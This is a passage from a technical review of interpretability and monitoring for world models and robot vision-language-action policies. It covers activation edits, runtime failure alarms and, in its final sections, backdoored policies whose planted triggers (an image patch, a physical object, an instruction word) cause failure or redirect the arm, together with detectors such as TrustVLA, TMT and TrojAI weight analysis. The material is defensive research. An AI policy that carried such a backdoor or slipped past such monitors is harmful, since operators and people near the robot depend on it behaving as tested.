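$$w^{\top}\left(x+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)=w^{\top}x+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

A large enough $\alpha$ will produce any judgement, whether or not the network uses the direction.

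The paper also reports that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect and concludes that the relevant representation is confined to layer 5 and earlier, but the probe reads layer 5, so edits to later layers could not have changed its score. Edits at layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because the change had to persist through up to five layers of processing. These edits altered the judgement at layer 5, but the experiment did not measure whether they changed anything after that layer. As a next step, the paper proposes decoding the edited activations into video, which would make any effect visible.

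Joseph and colleagues tried to steer motion by editing a video encoder's activations to change the direction of a ball's movement, then decoding that direction from the edited activations. Editing along a single probe direction left an average error of more than 80°, hardly better than the 90° expected from an unrelated direction. Editing along all the dozens of directions they had found reduced the error to less than 0.5°, which suggests that an evaluator may need to change dozens of dimensions at once. But the measure was again a decoded value, and in Rayworld such a value could reach its target while the prediction stayed the same.

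The better positive evidence comes from *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, where steering video generators visibly reversed a rolling ball. The ball's direction, left or right, is also a coarser target than its exact position, and coarse targets were easier to steer in Rayworld.

### Edits that fade

An edit may also work at first and then disappear. When Brodjian and colleagues used the inverse map to move a disc and let the Rayworld network continue from its own predictions, the edit index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 in a single step. The network rereads the whole history at each step, and only the newest frame showed the disc in its new place. The researchers made the edit last by calculating where the disc would have been in every earlier frame and rewriting the history to match. This was possible because the discs move in straight lines, whereas the earlier positions of a cup that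 has tipped over are much harder to calculate.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, measured this kind of fading in three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which uses a transformer to predict compact states. They trained each on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and the platform game CoinRun. The researchers let each model make four predictions, edited its activations during the next one and then let it run for eight more steps without interference. They compared the result with an unedited run that had the same actions and random noise. If $q(h)$ is the accuracy of the prediction $h$ steps after the edit, the sustained gain is

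$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\left[q_{\text{edited}}(h)-q_{\text{unedited}}(h)\right]$$

leaving out any frames that could not be scored reliably.

Yao and colleagues used activation patching, with activations computed from the real observations, as a reference. In a CoinRun example they chose to illustrate how the effect fades, patching STORM raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unpatched run, so the benefit of the patch had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7.

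They also tested ten editors that estimate the correction without the reference activations, including inverted probes, average differences between activations, regression models and small neural networks. The table shows average gains over the unedited runs in percentage points. The last column gives the result for whichever of the ten did best on the test data, which slightly overstates their performance. Each task has its own measure of accuracy, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

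| World model and task | Patching, edited step | Patching, next 8 steps | Best fitted editor, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
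| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

Patching had a lasting benefit in all nine cases, so edits do not always vanish as quickly as they did in Rayworld. One likely reason is that these edits moved the prediction towards what really happened, whereas moving a disc in Rayworld contradicted everything the network had seen. The average benefit still shrank over longer measurement periods in five of the nine cases. But it grew for DIAMOND on Cartpole, so measuring only the edited step can also underestimate an edit's benefit.

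The fitted editors did much worse in eight of the nine cases, perhaps partly because they learned from only 15 to 36 edited moments per task. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on the test data than on the validation data, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. The results show that good corrections are hard to estimate from a few examples, but not how well the same editors would work with thousands.

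The edits were also hard to score. Yao and colleagues had planned to include Breakout, one of the games in Zhang's study, and score the ball's position. Their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, but in only 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. They replaced the game with CoinRun because they couldn't check whether an edit had moved the ball when the ball was missing from the prediction.

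Restoring parts of each model's state to their unedited values one step after the edit showed how the effects persist. In DIAMOND, which predicts each frame from the previous four, nearly all of the effect persisted through the newest frame. On Crafter, restoring that frame reduced the later gain from 5.43 points to 0.01, while restoring the three older frames left it at 5.40. In DreamerV3, the effect persisted mainly through the recurrent memory, a running summary that the model updates at every step. In STORM, it persisted through both the latest state and the stored history. The best place to make a lasting edit therefore depends on how a model carries information forward.

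Yao and colleagues then retrained one of the editors to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction. This increased the sustained gain in five of the nine cases. The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but on CoinRun DIAMOND's gain of 0.39 became a loss of 1.17.

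## Failure alarms during execution: internal signals against action signals

A robot arm that has just missed its grasp on a tin of soup often moves its empty gripper to the basket and opens it there anyway. An alarm that detected the miss could stop the arm or call a person. Such an alarm can use the policy's activations (white-box) or only the motor commands (black-box), which anyone running the robot can record. Researchers have tested both kinds on the same rollouts, so their performance can be compared directly.

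### A failure score from activations

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) describe a detector of the same name that reads a VLA's last layer. When they plotted activations of π0-FAST in two dimensions, those from failing runs gathered in one region, regardless of the task. In one run, the activations moved into this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. The shared region suggested that a single detector could cover many tasks, including tasks missing from its training data.

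To train SAFE, the researchers ran each policy many times, recorded the activation $e_t$ at every step and labelled each whole rollout as a success or a failure. Nobody had to mark the moment when things went wrong. A small network $g$ turns each activation into a number, the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma\left(g(e_k)\right)$$

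If the first three steps give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.1. Training minimises one sum for each failed rollout and a different one for each successful rollout:

$$L_{\text{failure}}=\sum_{t}(t-s_t),\qquad L_{\text{success}}=\sum_{t}s_t$$

This pushes the score towards its maximum, $t$, in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. This version is called SAFE-MLP. SAFE-LSTM replaces the running total with a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier activations. Both add less than a millisecond to each step.

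SAFE-MLP had an average ROC-AUC of 0.780 on tasks held out of training, measured over whole rollouts in four simulated settings. Gu and colleagues also tested STAC-Single, which uses only the robot's commands and measures how much successive action chunks disagree. It cannot run on OpenVLA, which outputs one command at a time. In the three settings where both detectors work, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.795 and STAC-Single averaged 0.737.

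### Conformal calibration of the threshold

Someone still has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. Conformal calibration sets it from successful rollouts that the detector did not use in training. Suppose an evaluator has $n=19$ of these and accepts false alarms in at most 15% of successful runs ($\alpha=0.15$). In the simplest version, the evaluator takes the highest score from each rollout, sorts the 19 scores from low to high and picks the one at position

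$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 20\times 0.85\rceil=17$$

If the 17th score is 2.4, the alarm sounds for any score above 2.4. A new successful rollout is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3 in 20, or 15%, chance of scoring above the 17th score.

SAFE changes the threshold over time because a running total rises even in a successful rollout. The threshold at step $t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at that step plus a margin, which the evaluator calibrates in a similar way.

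The guarantee limits how often successful runs trigger false alarms, but it does not cover how many failures the detector will catch or how many alarms will be correct. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the detector catches eight of the ten failures. If the detector also raises false alarms in 15% of the successful runs, the operator gets eight correct alarms and 13 or 14 false ones.

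The guarantee also requires that the calibration rollouts resemble those in deployment. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE when they did not, by running π0 on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. SAFE was scored by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. It averaged 0.41 across a wide range of thresholds, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. Adding rollouts with altered scenes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. With π0-FAST, the same additions raised it from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 from always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

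### An alarm that reads only commands

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the commands alone are enough for an early alarm. Their detector uses the overlap between action chunks. If π0 plans 50 commands and carries out the first 16 before planning again, the other 34 cover moments that the next chunk also covers. A policy that is making steady progress should mostly keep to its plan.

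Let $H$ be the number of commands in a chunk, $R$ the number carried out before the next chunk and $D$ the number of values in each command. If $a_{k|t}$ is the command for moment $k$ that the policy planned at time $t$, the disagreement between the overlapping parts is

$$\text{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-R)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-R-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i|t-R}-a_{t+i|t}\right\rVert^2$$

TCE stands for temporal consistency error. The second signal is the size of the new chunk:

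$$\text{ACM}_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i|t}\right\rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose each command is a single number, a chunk has four commands and the arm carries out two. The two unused commands from the old chunk, 0.3 and 0.2, were meant for the next two moments. If the new chunk is 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the disagreement is (0 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.005 and the magnitude is 0.33. If the arm reverses and the new chunk is −0.5, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4, the disagreement rises to 0.64 and the magnitude to 1.01. OpenVLA has no overlapping chunks, so the squared change from one command to the next replaces the disagreement.

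ActProbe passes both signals, along with the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction, to a recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters. It learns from whole-rollout labels, as SAFE does, and applies the simple conformal threshold to its highest score so far.

Huang and colleagues compared it with four versions of SAFE on LIBERO and RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. Two of the four versions use a different training target. The table gives the ROC-AUC over the first quarter of each rollout.

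| Policy and benchmark | Tasks | ActProbe | STAC-Single | SAFE-MLP | Best SAFE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | Seen | 0.801 | 0.653 | 0.773 | 0.796 |
| π0, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.714 | 0.652 | 0.589 | 0.628 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Seen | 0.763 | – | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.738 | – | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Seen | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Unseen | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.615 | 0.659 |
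| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | Seen | 0.700 | 0.623 | 0.737 | 0.749 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | Unseen | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.710 | 0.731 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, multi-stage | Seen | 0.827 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.809 |

ActProbe led in all four settings with unseen tasks, while a version of SAFE led in two of the five settings with seen tasks. ActProbe's lead on unseen tasks was large for π0 and GR00T but negligible for π0.5. When Huang and colleagues tested the same two signals again in a separate experiment, the unseen-task score rose from 0.714 to 0.747 for π0 and fell from 0.763 to 0.733 for GR00T. Differences of about 0.03 may therefore be noise.

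The researchers ran the competing detectors themselves, using SAFE's released code with its default settings. They had at most 50 rollouts per task, and only three unseen tasks in LIBERO and seven in RoboCasa. Limited data probably does not explain SAFE's lower scores, because ActProbe improved more than SAFE-MLP when the researchers trained both on up to 200 rollouts per task.

A small test on a humanoid robot shows how far these detectors are from practical use. Huang and colleagues applied detectors trained and calibrated in simulation to 24 real attempts at picking up a pear or a milk carton. ActProbe gave the right verdict in 11 attempts, SAFE-MLP in five and STAC-Single in one, while a coin toss would be right in about 12.

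Even an unreliable alarm can be useful when false alarms do little harm. In simulated training, stopping rollouts that ActProbe flagged as likely to fail let a policy reach the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions.

### Whether internal probes learn the scene

Huang and colleagues argue that SAFE does worse on new tasks because activations mix the appearance of the scene with what the policy is doing. A small network may learn what failure looks like in one kitchen but struggle to recognize it in another. The results for π0 fit this explanation, since SAFE-MLP's score dropped sharply, by more than twice as much as ActProbe's.

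The drop could also come from the way SAFE learns. Its training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including the early steps in which the robot did nothing wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a detector on similar activations with a different objective. If $s^{\text{fail}}_t$ and $s^{\text{succ}}_t$ are the scores in a failed and a successful rollout, the main part of the loss is

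$$\max\left(0,\ m-\max_t s^{\text{fail}}_t+\max_t s^{\text{succ}}_t\right)$$

This requires the highest score in the failed rollout to exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin $m$. It doesn't specify when the failed rollout's highest score should occur, so the network can learn the timing. A second term encourages higher scores after the sharpest rise in score than before it.

Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. On unseen LIBERO tasks, their detector scored 0.834 for OpenVLA and 0.892 for π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for SAFE-MLP. With π0, it did as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. Activations can therefore support a detector that transfers to new tasks, and SAFE's weakness on them comes at least partly from its training. ActProbe appeared a month later, so the comparison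 does not include it.

ActProbe's lead comes partly from the task instruction, which it uses along with the robot's commands. Huang and colleagues trained separate detectors for five categories of GR00T's tasks. On unseen pick-and-place tasks, ActProbe scored 0.725 with the instruction and 0.612 without it, while SAFE-MLP scored 0.685. Without the instruction, ActProbe still led in three of the five categories. The instruction gives the detector context, since a large movement may be normal when opening a door but a sign of failure when placing a cup.

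A direct test of the explanation would change the wallpaper or the colour of the table while keeping the arm's movements the same. If SAFE's score changed and its accuracy fell, the scene's appearance would be the likely cause.

### Comparing detectors after the same number of steps

Measuring the first quarter of each rollout can also distort the comparison. Successful rollouts usually end early, while failed ones run until time-out. If the quarter is calculated from each rollout's own length, it covers more steps in a failure than in a success. ActProbe receives the elapsed time and SAFE-MLP's total grows with every step, so both could score failures higher just because more steps have passed.

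Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, avoided the problem by comparing detectors after a fixed number of commands. They ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions. Of the 1,400 rollouts, 649 failed, and all 1,400 were still running after 60 commands. They retrained ActProbe and SAFE on these rollouts, holding out one task at a time. Their own detector, VLA-Scope, combines commands, activations and a guess at which condition has changed. The table gives ROC-AUCs.

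| Detector | After 30 commands | After 60 commands |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.729 | 0.806 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.687 | 0.741 |
| VLA-Scope | 0.768 | 0.850 |

ActProbe again did better than SAFE on unseen tasks, but its lead over SAFE-MLP had almost disappeared by the 60th command.

These detectors differ in their networks and training as well as their inputs. Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of the inputs by refitting their own linear classifier with some inputs removed. After 60 commands, it scored 0.791 without activations from the run, 0.834 without the action features and 0.850 with both. For this classifier, activations were therefore more informative than commands, and adding them to the commands improved the forecast, though a more flexible readout of the commands might reduce that gain. The comparison resembles Ghorbani's test of what a layer adds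 to a model's output.

OpenVLA also puts action signals at a disadvantage, because it doesn't output chunks of actions and so gives a detector no overlapping plans to compare. The ablation may give different results for π0 or another policy that outputs chunks.

Zhu and colleagues' figures also show that ROC-AUC can leave out much of how an alarm would perform in use. A single check after 60 commands, with the alarm set at a risk of 0.5, caught 70.7% of failures and flagged 12.5% of successes. But a real alarm would stop the robot the first time the risk crossed 0.5. By the 60th command, the risk had crossed 0.5 at least once in 83.5% of failures and 50.7% of successes. Conformal calibration on the highest score in each rollout accounts for such brief crossings, but it raises the threshold, so the alarm misses more failures.

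### Joining activations and commands

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined the two kinds of signal in a detector that needs no failed rollouts for training. One part measures how unusual the policy's last-layer activations are. Ordinary distance would treat a deviation of 5 in the same way in every coordinate, although some coordinates normally vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If $f$ is the activation, $\mu$ the average activation over the policy's training data and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary separately and together, the squared distance is

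$$(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first coordinate and only 0.25 in the second.

Seligmann and colleagues always compute the activations from the same starting noise, because random noise would make the activations vary even when the images stayed the same. They calculate a separate distance for each command token and keep the largest.

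The other part measures the disagreement between overlapping chunks, much as ActProbe does, but relative to how far the arm is about to move:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{D(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=0}^{H-R-1}\left|a_{t+i|t-R,\,d}-a_{t+i|t,\,d}\right|$$

Here $v_d$ is the range of the planned movement in direction $d$. A one-centimetre disagreement counts as 0.5 when the planned movement spans two centimetres, and as 0.05 when it spans 20. A running average smooths the result, so a single change of plan does not trigger the alarm. VLA-FAIL sounds the alarm if either part exceeds its own threshold.

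Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task, and on LIBERO-Plus. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more failures. A perfect detector scores 1. The table averages scores over tasks or suites. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the measure depends on how often the policy fails.

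| Policy and test | Activation distance | Chunk consistency | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, six real tasks | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, six real tasks | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On average, the combination never beat chunk consistency alone. It beat both of its parts in only three of the 12 pairings of policy and real task, by at most 0.03. Seligmann and colleagues recommend it because it is steadier across tasks. On X-VLA's drawer task, for example, it scored 0.91 against 0.83 for chunk consistency, but on π0.5's kitchen task it scored 0.74 against 0.99. The clearest benefit of adding activations was earlier warning for X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus. For π0.5, the combination warned no earlier than chunk consistency.

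Commands were a better signal than activations here, but activations were better in Zhu and colleagues' ablation. The policies differ, since π0.5 and X-VLA output overlapping chunks and OpenVLA does not. The detectors also differ in how they use activations. Zhu and colleagues' classifier learned from failed rollouts which activations precede failure. The Mahalanobis distance measures only how unusual an activation is, and a policy can succeed in an unusual scene. Activations may therefore be more useful to an evaluator with many recorded failures than to one with none.

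A small calibration set can also make a detector miss most failures, even if it ranks rollouts fairly well. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated on 20 successful rollouts with $\alpha=0.05$. At that size, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest score in the set, so one success with an unusually high score can raise the threshold for every later run. On one real task with π0.5, the activation distance caught only 3% of failures at its calibrated threshold, although its area under the curve was 0.73.

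The two parts of VLA-FAIL tend to catch different failures. Chunk consistency responds to fast, jerky movements, while activation distance is better at catching a robot that keeps repeating the same attempt or makes a default movement that does not fit the scene. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. This gap is serious because LIBERO-trained policies often move smoothly towards the wrong object.

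An outside observer could in principle catch such errors by comparing the camera images with the instruction. Park and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.712 and took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.843 and took a thousandth of a second per step.

### Whether the warning comes in time

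An alarm is of little use once the failure can no longer be avoided. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) compared the timing of warnings with an estimated point of no return. They saved the simulator's state at intervals during OpenVLA's rollouts, then restored each state and let the policy continue from it several times. The point of no return is the first saved state from which the policy's estimated chance of success is at most 10% and remains that low for the rest of the rollout.

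Before this point, a detector using sparse-autoencoder features had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79), and one using raw activations had 0.65. The two intervals overlap widely. The table shows how the feature-based detector would perform at different alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Typical warning before the point of no return |
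|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

An operator who tolerates false alarms in one of every seven successful runs would therefore get a timely warning of only a third of the failures. The point of no return also applies only to the policy acting alone, so a person who took over after that point might still rescue the task.

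Some of this detector's accuracy may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of rollouts at putting a book in a caddy and in 12% at putting two moka pots on a stove, so a detector that identified only the moka pots would predict many outcomes correctly. Gu and colleagues prevented this in their real-robot tests by collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. Rogers and colleagues compared their detectors with a baseline that ignores the run, so their results do not show whether an alarm based on commands would have warned as early.

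### Predicting a failure and identifying its mode

A monitor can predict that a rollout will fail without identifying how. SAFE outputs a single score, which is trained to rise for any failure, whether a missed grasp, a slipping object or a frozen arm. Gu and colleagues found all three among the rollouts that triggered alarms, but they identified them by watching the videos. If activations from different failures cluster in one region, SAFE can more easily recognise failure on new tasks, but its score cannot distinguish between those failures. MIND similarly matched a monitor that read the full activations, yet often misidentified the type of failure.

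VLA-Scope goes further and names the condition that has changed. From the first image and instruction, it picked the correct one of seven categories, such as a moved camera or altered lighting, in 91% of cases. This can help an engineer reproduce a failure, but it does not identify the failure mode either. OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of rollouts with a changed camera position and in 27.5% with a changed layout, so a changed condition does not always cause a failure. When it does, the robot can miss a grasp in one run and freeze in another under the same condition.

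Rogers and colleagues tried to find the modes themselves. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they took the 30 rollouts in which it was most active and counted the failures. For one feature, 29 of the 30 rollouts were failures, spread over four tasks, and the feature was most active when the arm was almost still near its target. The researchers then had a vision-language model describe video clips of the moments when each feature's activity rose most. For another feature linked to failure, the model described the gripper hovering close to the moka pot's handle without moving the pot.

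Each description was tested on how well it predicted its feature's activity in new clips. The average ROC-AUC across 12 pairs of feature and task was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions. The hovering description scored 0.84, but a description of an open gripper approaching a pot scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

The features can therefore sort failed rollouts into recurring patterns, which saves an evaluator from watching hundreds of videos. But an evaluator can see hovering without examining the model's internals, and the feature's description doesn't explain why the gripper fails to close. As with MIND's diagnoses, testing whether the feature causes the failure would require suppressing it while the arm hovers and seeing whether the gripper then closes on the handle.

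## Planted failures: backdoored policies as a test with a known answer

When a white-box method finds nothing wrong with a robot policy, an evaluator can't tell whether the policy is sound or the method missed something. Researchers can test the method on a policy they have deliberately trained to fail. Such a backdoored policy works normally until a trigger appears, such as a white patch in the camera image, and then misbehaves. Ordinary trials don't show the failure, but the researchers know that it exists and what triggers it.

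Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested a backdoored OpenVLA on LIBERO's Spatial suite. It succeeded in 97.8% of 500 rollouts without the trigger and in none with the trigger in view. More trials without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. A policy with a different one, INFUSE, was trained again on clean data and then succeeded in 488 of 500 rollouts without its trigger and none of 500 with it.

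### Finding the part of the image responsible

Fu and colleagues built a detector, also called TrustVLA, that measures how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image. A language model's last step turns an activation into a score for each of the $V$ entries in its vocabulary. TrustVLA applies this step to the activations at every layer, takes the exponential of each score and adds up the results to get the total evidence $E$ for each token. The token's uncertainty is

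$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

If two image patches have evidence of $2V$ and $8V$, their uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.10, a difference of 0.15. If a trigger multiplies the evidence at both patches by ten, the uncertainties fall to about 0.045 and 0.012, and the difference shrinks to 0.033. Fu and colleagues found this narrowing in the late layers of both kinds of backdoored policy. With the trigger present, uncertainty in those layers became nearly uniform across the image, although it varied unusually widely in the earliest layer. TrustVLA combines five measures of uncertainty and evidence into a score $R$ and raises an alarm when $R$ exceeds a threshold set from normal rollouts.

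After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the part of the image responsible. It picks out patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole, then covers small groups of them and recomputes the score. For an image $X$ and a mask $M_S$ over region $S$, the drop is

$$\Delta(S)=R(X)-R(M_S(X))$$

Suppose the score is 8 and the threshold is 3. Covering the bowl lowers the score to 7.5, while covering a white patch on the table lowers it to 2. TrustVLA accepts the white patch as the cause, fills it in to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy.

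Across the four LIBERO suites, TrustVLA detected the first backdoor's trigger in 1,989 of the 2,000 rollouts that contained it, and INFUSE's trigger in all 2,000. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 rollouts without a trigger. For the first backdoor, repairing the image raised success from zero to 97.6% on the Spatial suite and from zero to 84.0% on the suite of long tasks. On a real arm running π0.5, the trigger, a purple block, reduced success to one in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the arm succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts at one task and 24 of 30 at the other, compared with 17 and 28 when the block was absent.

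The recovered rollouts are good evidence that TrustVLA found the right region, because changing only that region restored the behaviour. In a separate test on the first backdoor, choosing regions by attention alone led to success in 74.0% of triggered rollouts, compared with 88.4% for the full method. An evaluator without access to activations could also cover parts of the image, but would need to watch what the robot did each time. With the internal score, an evaluator can compare many masks before the arm moves. TrustVLA locates the patch in the image but does not explain how the patch changes the motor commands.

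### Telling a trigger from an unfamiliar task

A new task also changes the images and activations, so a detector that has learned what is normal on a few tasks may wrongly flag it as an attack. *TMT* (2026) describes a two-part detector designed for this situation. Both parts learn from rollouts without a trigger.

The first part checks the tokens that enter the transformer. It uses flow matching, as π0's action expert does, but applies it to normal tokens $X$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$. A network $f$ learns to predict $\epsilon-X$. When it receives $X$ with no noise added, it cannot know $\epsilon$, which averages zero, so its best answer is $-X$. For $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, the anomaly score measures how far the network is from that answer:

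$$s=\frac{\lVert X+f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

The network was trained only on normal tokens, so its error should be larger on unusual ones. It also receives the average of the tokens from the previous control step, as a summary of what the robot just saw.

The second part predicts how each layer changes the activations. If $H_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual size of the change at that layer, the quantity to predict is

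$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Suppose a layer normally raises a value from 2 to 3, and $\sigma_\ell$ is 1. If the layer raises the value from 2 to 5 when a trigger is present, the predicted change is 1 but the actual change is 3. TMT averages the squared errors over the tokens with the largest errors. It raises an alarm when either part's score exceeds its threshold.

TMT was trained on three of LIBERO's ten long tasks and tested on others, using OpenVLA-OFT with three backdoors. BadVLA disrupts the task, GoBA directs the arm toward a different object, and DropVLA opens the gripper at the wrong time. The comparison included ten other detectors, several of them built for ordinary failures. STRIP measures how the policy's outputs respond to altered images. RND learns which robot states are normal and does not use activations. FIPER raises an alarm when the policy's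 internal encoding is unusual and its possible action chunks also vary widely. ReDiffuser adapts a confidence measure from robot planning. The table gives the percentage of triggered rollouts detected, with the percentage of false alarms in brackets.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100 (0.6) | 83.4 (8.6) | 73.6 (0) |
| TrustVLA | 100 (0.6) | 18.0 (50.9) | 0.4 (0.4) |
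| STRIP | 22.6 (0) | 4.0 (0) | 0.8 (2.0) |
| RND | 1.4 (8.6) | 0.6 (37.4) | 16.8 (30.4) |
| FIPER | 0 (1.7) | 5.1 (1.1) | 26.0 (0) |
| ReDiffuser | 100 (4.0) | 15.1 (0.3) | 22.8 (0) |

TMT has a large lead on GoBA and DropVLA, but its second part monitors a single layer selected after the first part has caught a triggered rollout on a familiar task, an advantage the other detectors apparently lacked. On unseen tasks, the first part alone detected only 0.6% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts, so nearly all of TMT's success there came from the second part. The results therefore show that TMT can recognise a backdoor in a new task after detecting it in a familiar one, but not that it would catch a backdoor that first activates in an unfamiliar task.

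Some of the low scores also reflect poorly placed thresholds rather than weak signals. STRIP had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on GoBA, yet caught only 4% of triggered rollouts at the threshold it had learned from three tasks. Given normal rollouts from all the tasks, it caught 80.4%. RND improved even more, detecting 99.2%, 85.8% and 60.0% of rollouts with the three backdoors, with false alarms in 3% to 4% of normal runs. The robot's movements were therefore often enough to reveal a backdoor on familiar tasks. However, RND's average delay after the trigger appeared was 11 to 26 control steps, depending on the backdoor, while TMT's was at most about three.

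TrustVLA's poor result on GoBA is harder to excuse, because it still detected only 18.6% of triggered rollouts when given normal rollouts from every task, hardly better than with less data. GoBA's trigger is a physical object that occupies a small part of the image, the kind Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA to find. The pattern they found in two backdoors may not extend to one that makes the robot competently pursue another goal. DropVLA, by contrast, is outside the range of attacks they set out to cover, because its trigger includes a word in the instruction.

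TMT's advantage was smaller on other policies. For GoBA on π0.5, it detected 87.7% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms, while FIPER detected 86.7% but raised false alarms in 8.0% of normal runs. In trials on a real arm running π0.5, TMT learned from two pick-and-place tasks and was tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT and RND both detected every GoBA rollout without a false alarm. In one demonstration, the arm was supposed to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife when an eggplant was on the table. A change that large is visible in the arm's joint readings, so the real trials don't show that the activations were needed.

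### Searching for a backdoor without its trigger

TrustVLA and TMT respond only when the trigger is present. They can stop a failure as it starts, but an evaluator who runs them on ordinary tasks before deployment would get no warning that the policy has a backdoor. Predicting the failure requires a method that searches the policy itself.

The US government's TrojAI programme tested many such methods on several kinds of network. Its organisers trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them on a closed server and scored detectors on whether they correctly identified the backdoored ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to find an input that makes it misbehave. Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's learned weights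 and needs no inputs.

A simple form of weight analysis, which *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) introduced, lists all of a model's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}\theta+b)}}$$

The detector learns $w$ and $b$ from models labelled clean or backdoored, keeping only the 1,000 or so weights that best separate the two groups. On two sets of small policies that steer an agent around lava in a grid, it reached ROC-AUCs of 1.00 and 0.89. TrojAI also included a simulated vehicle that uses lidar to drive to a target. When other moving objects got into a certain formation around it, the backdoored version drove at an obstacle instead. The eight detectors that met the programme's performance threshold averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.950 on these policies.

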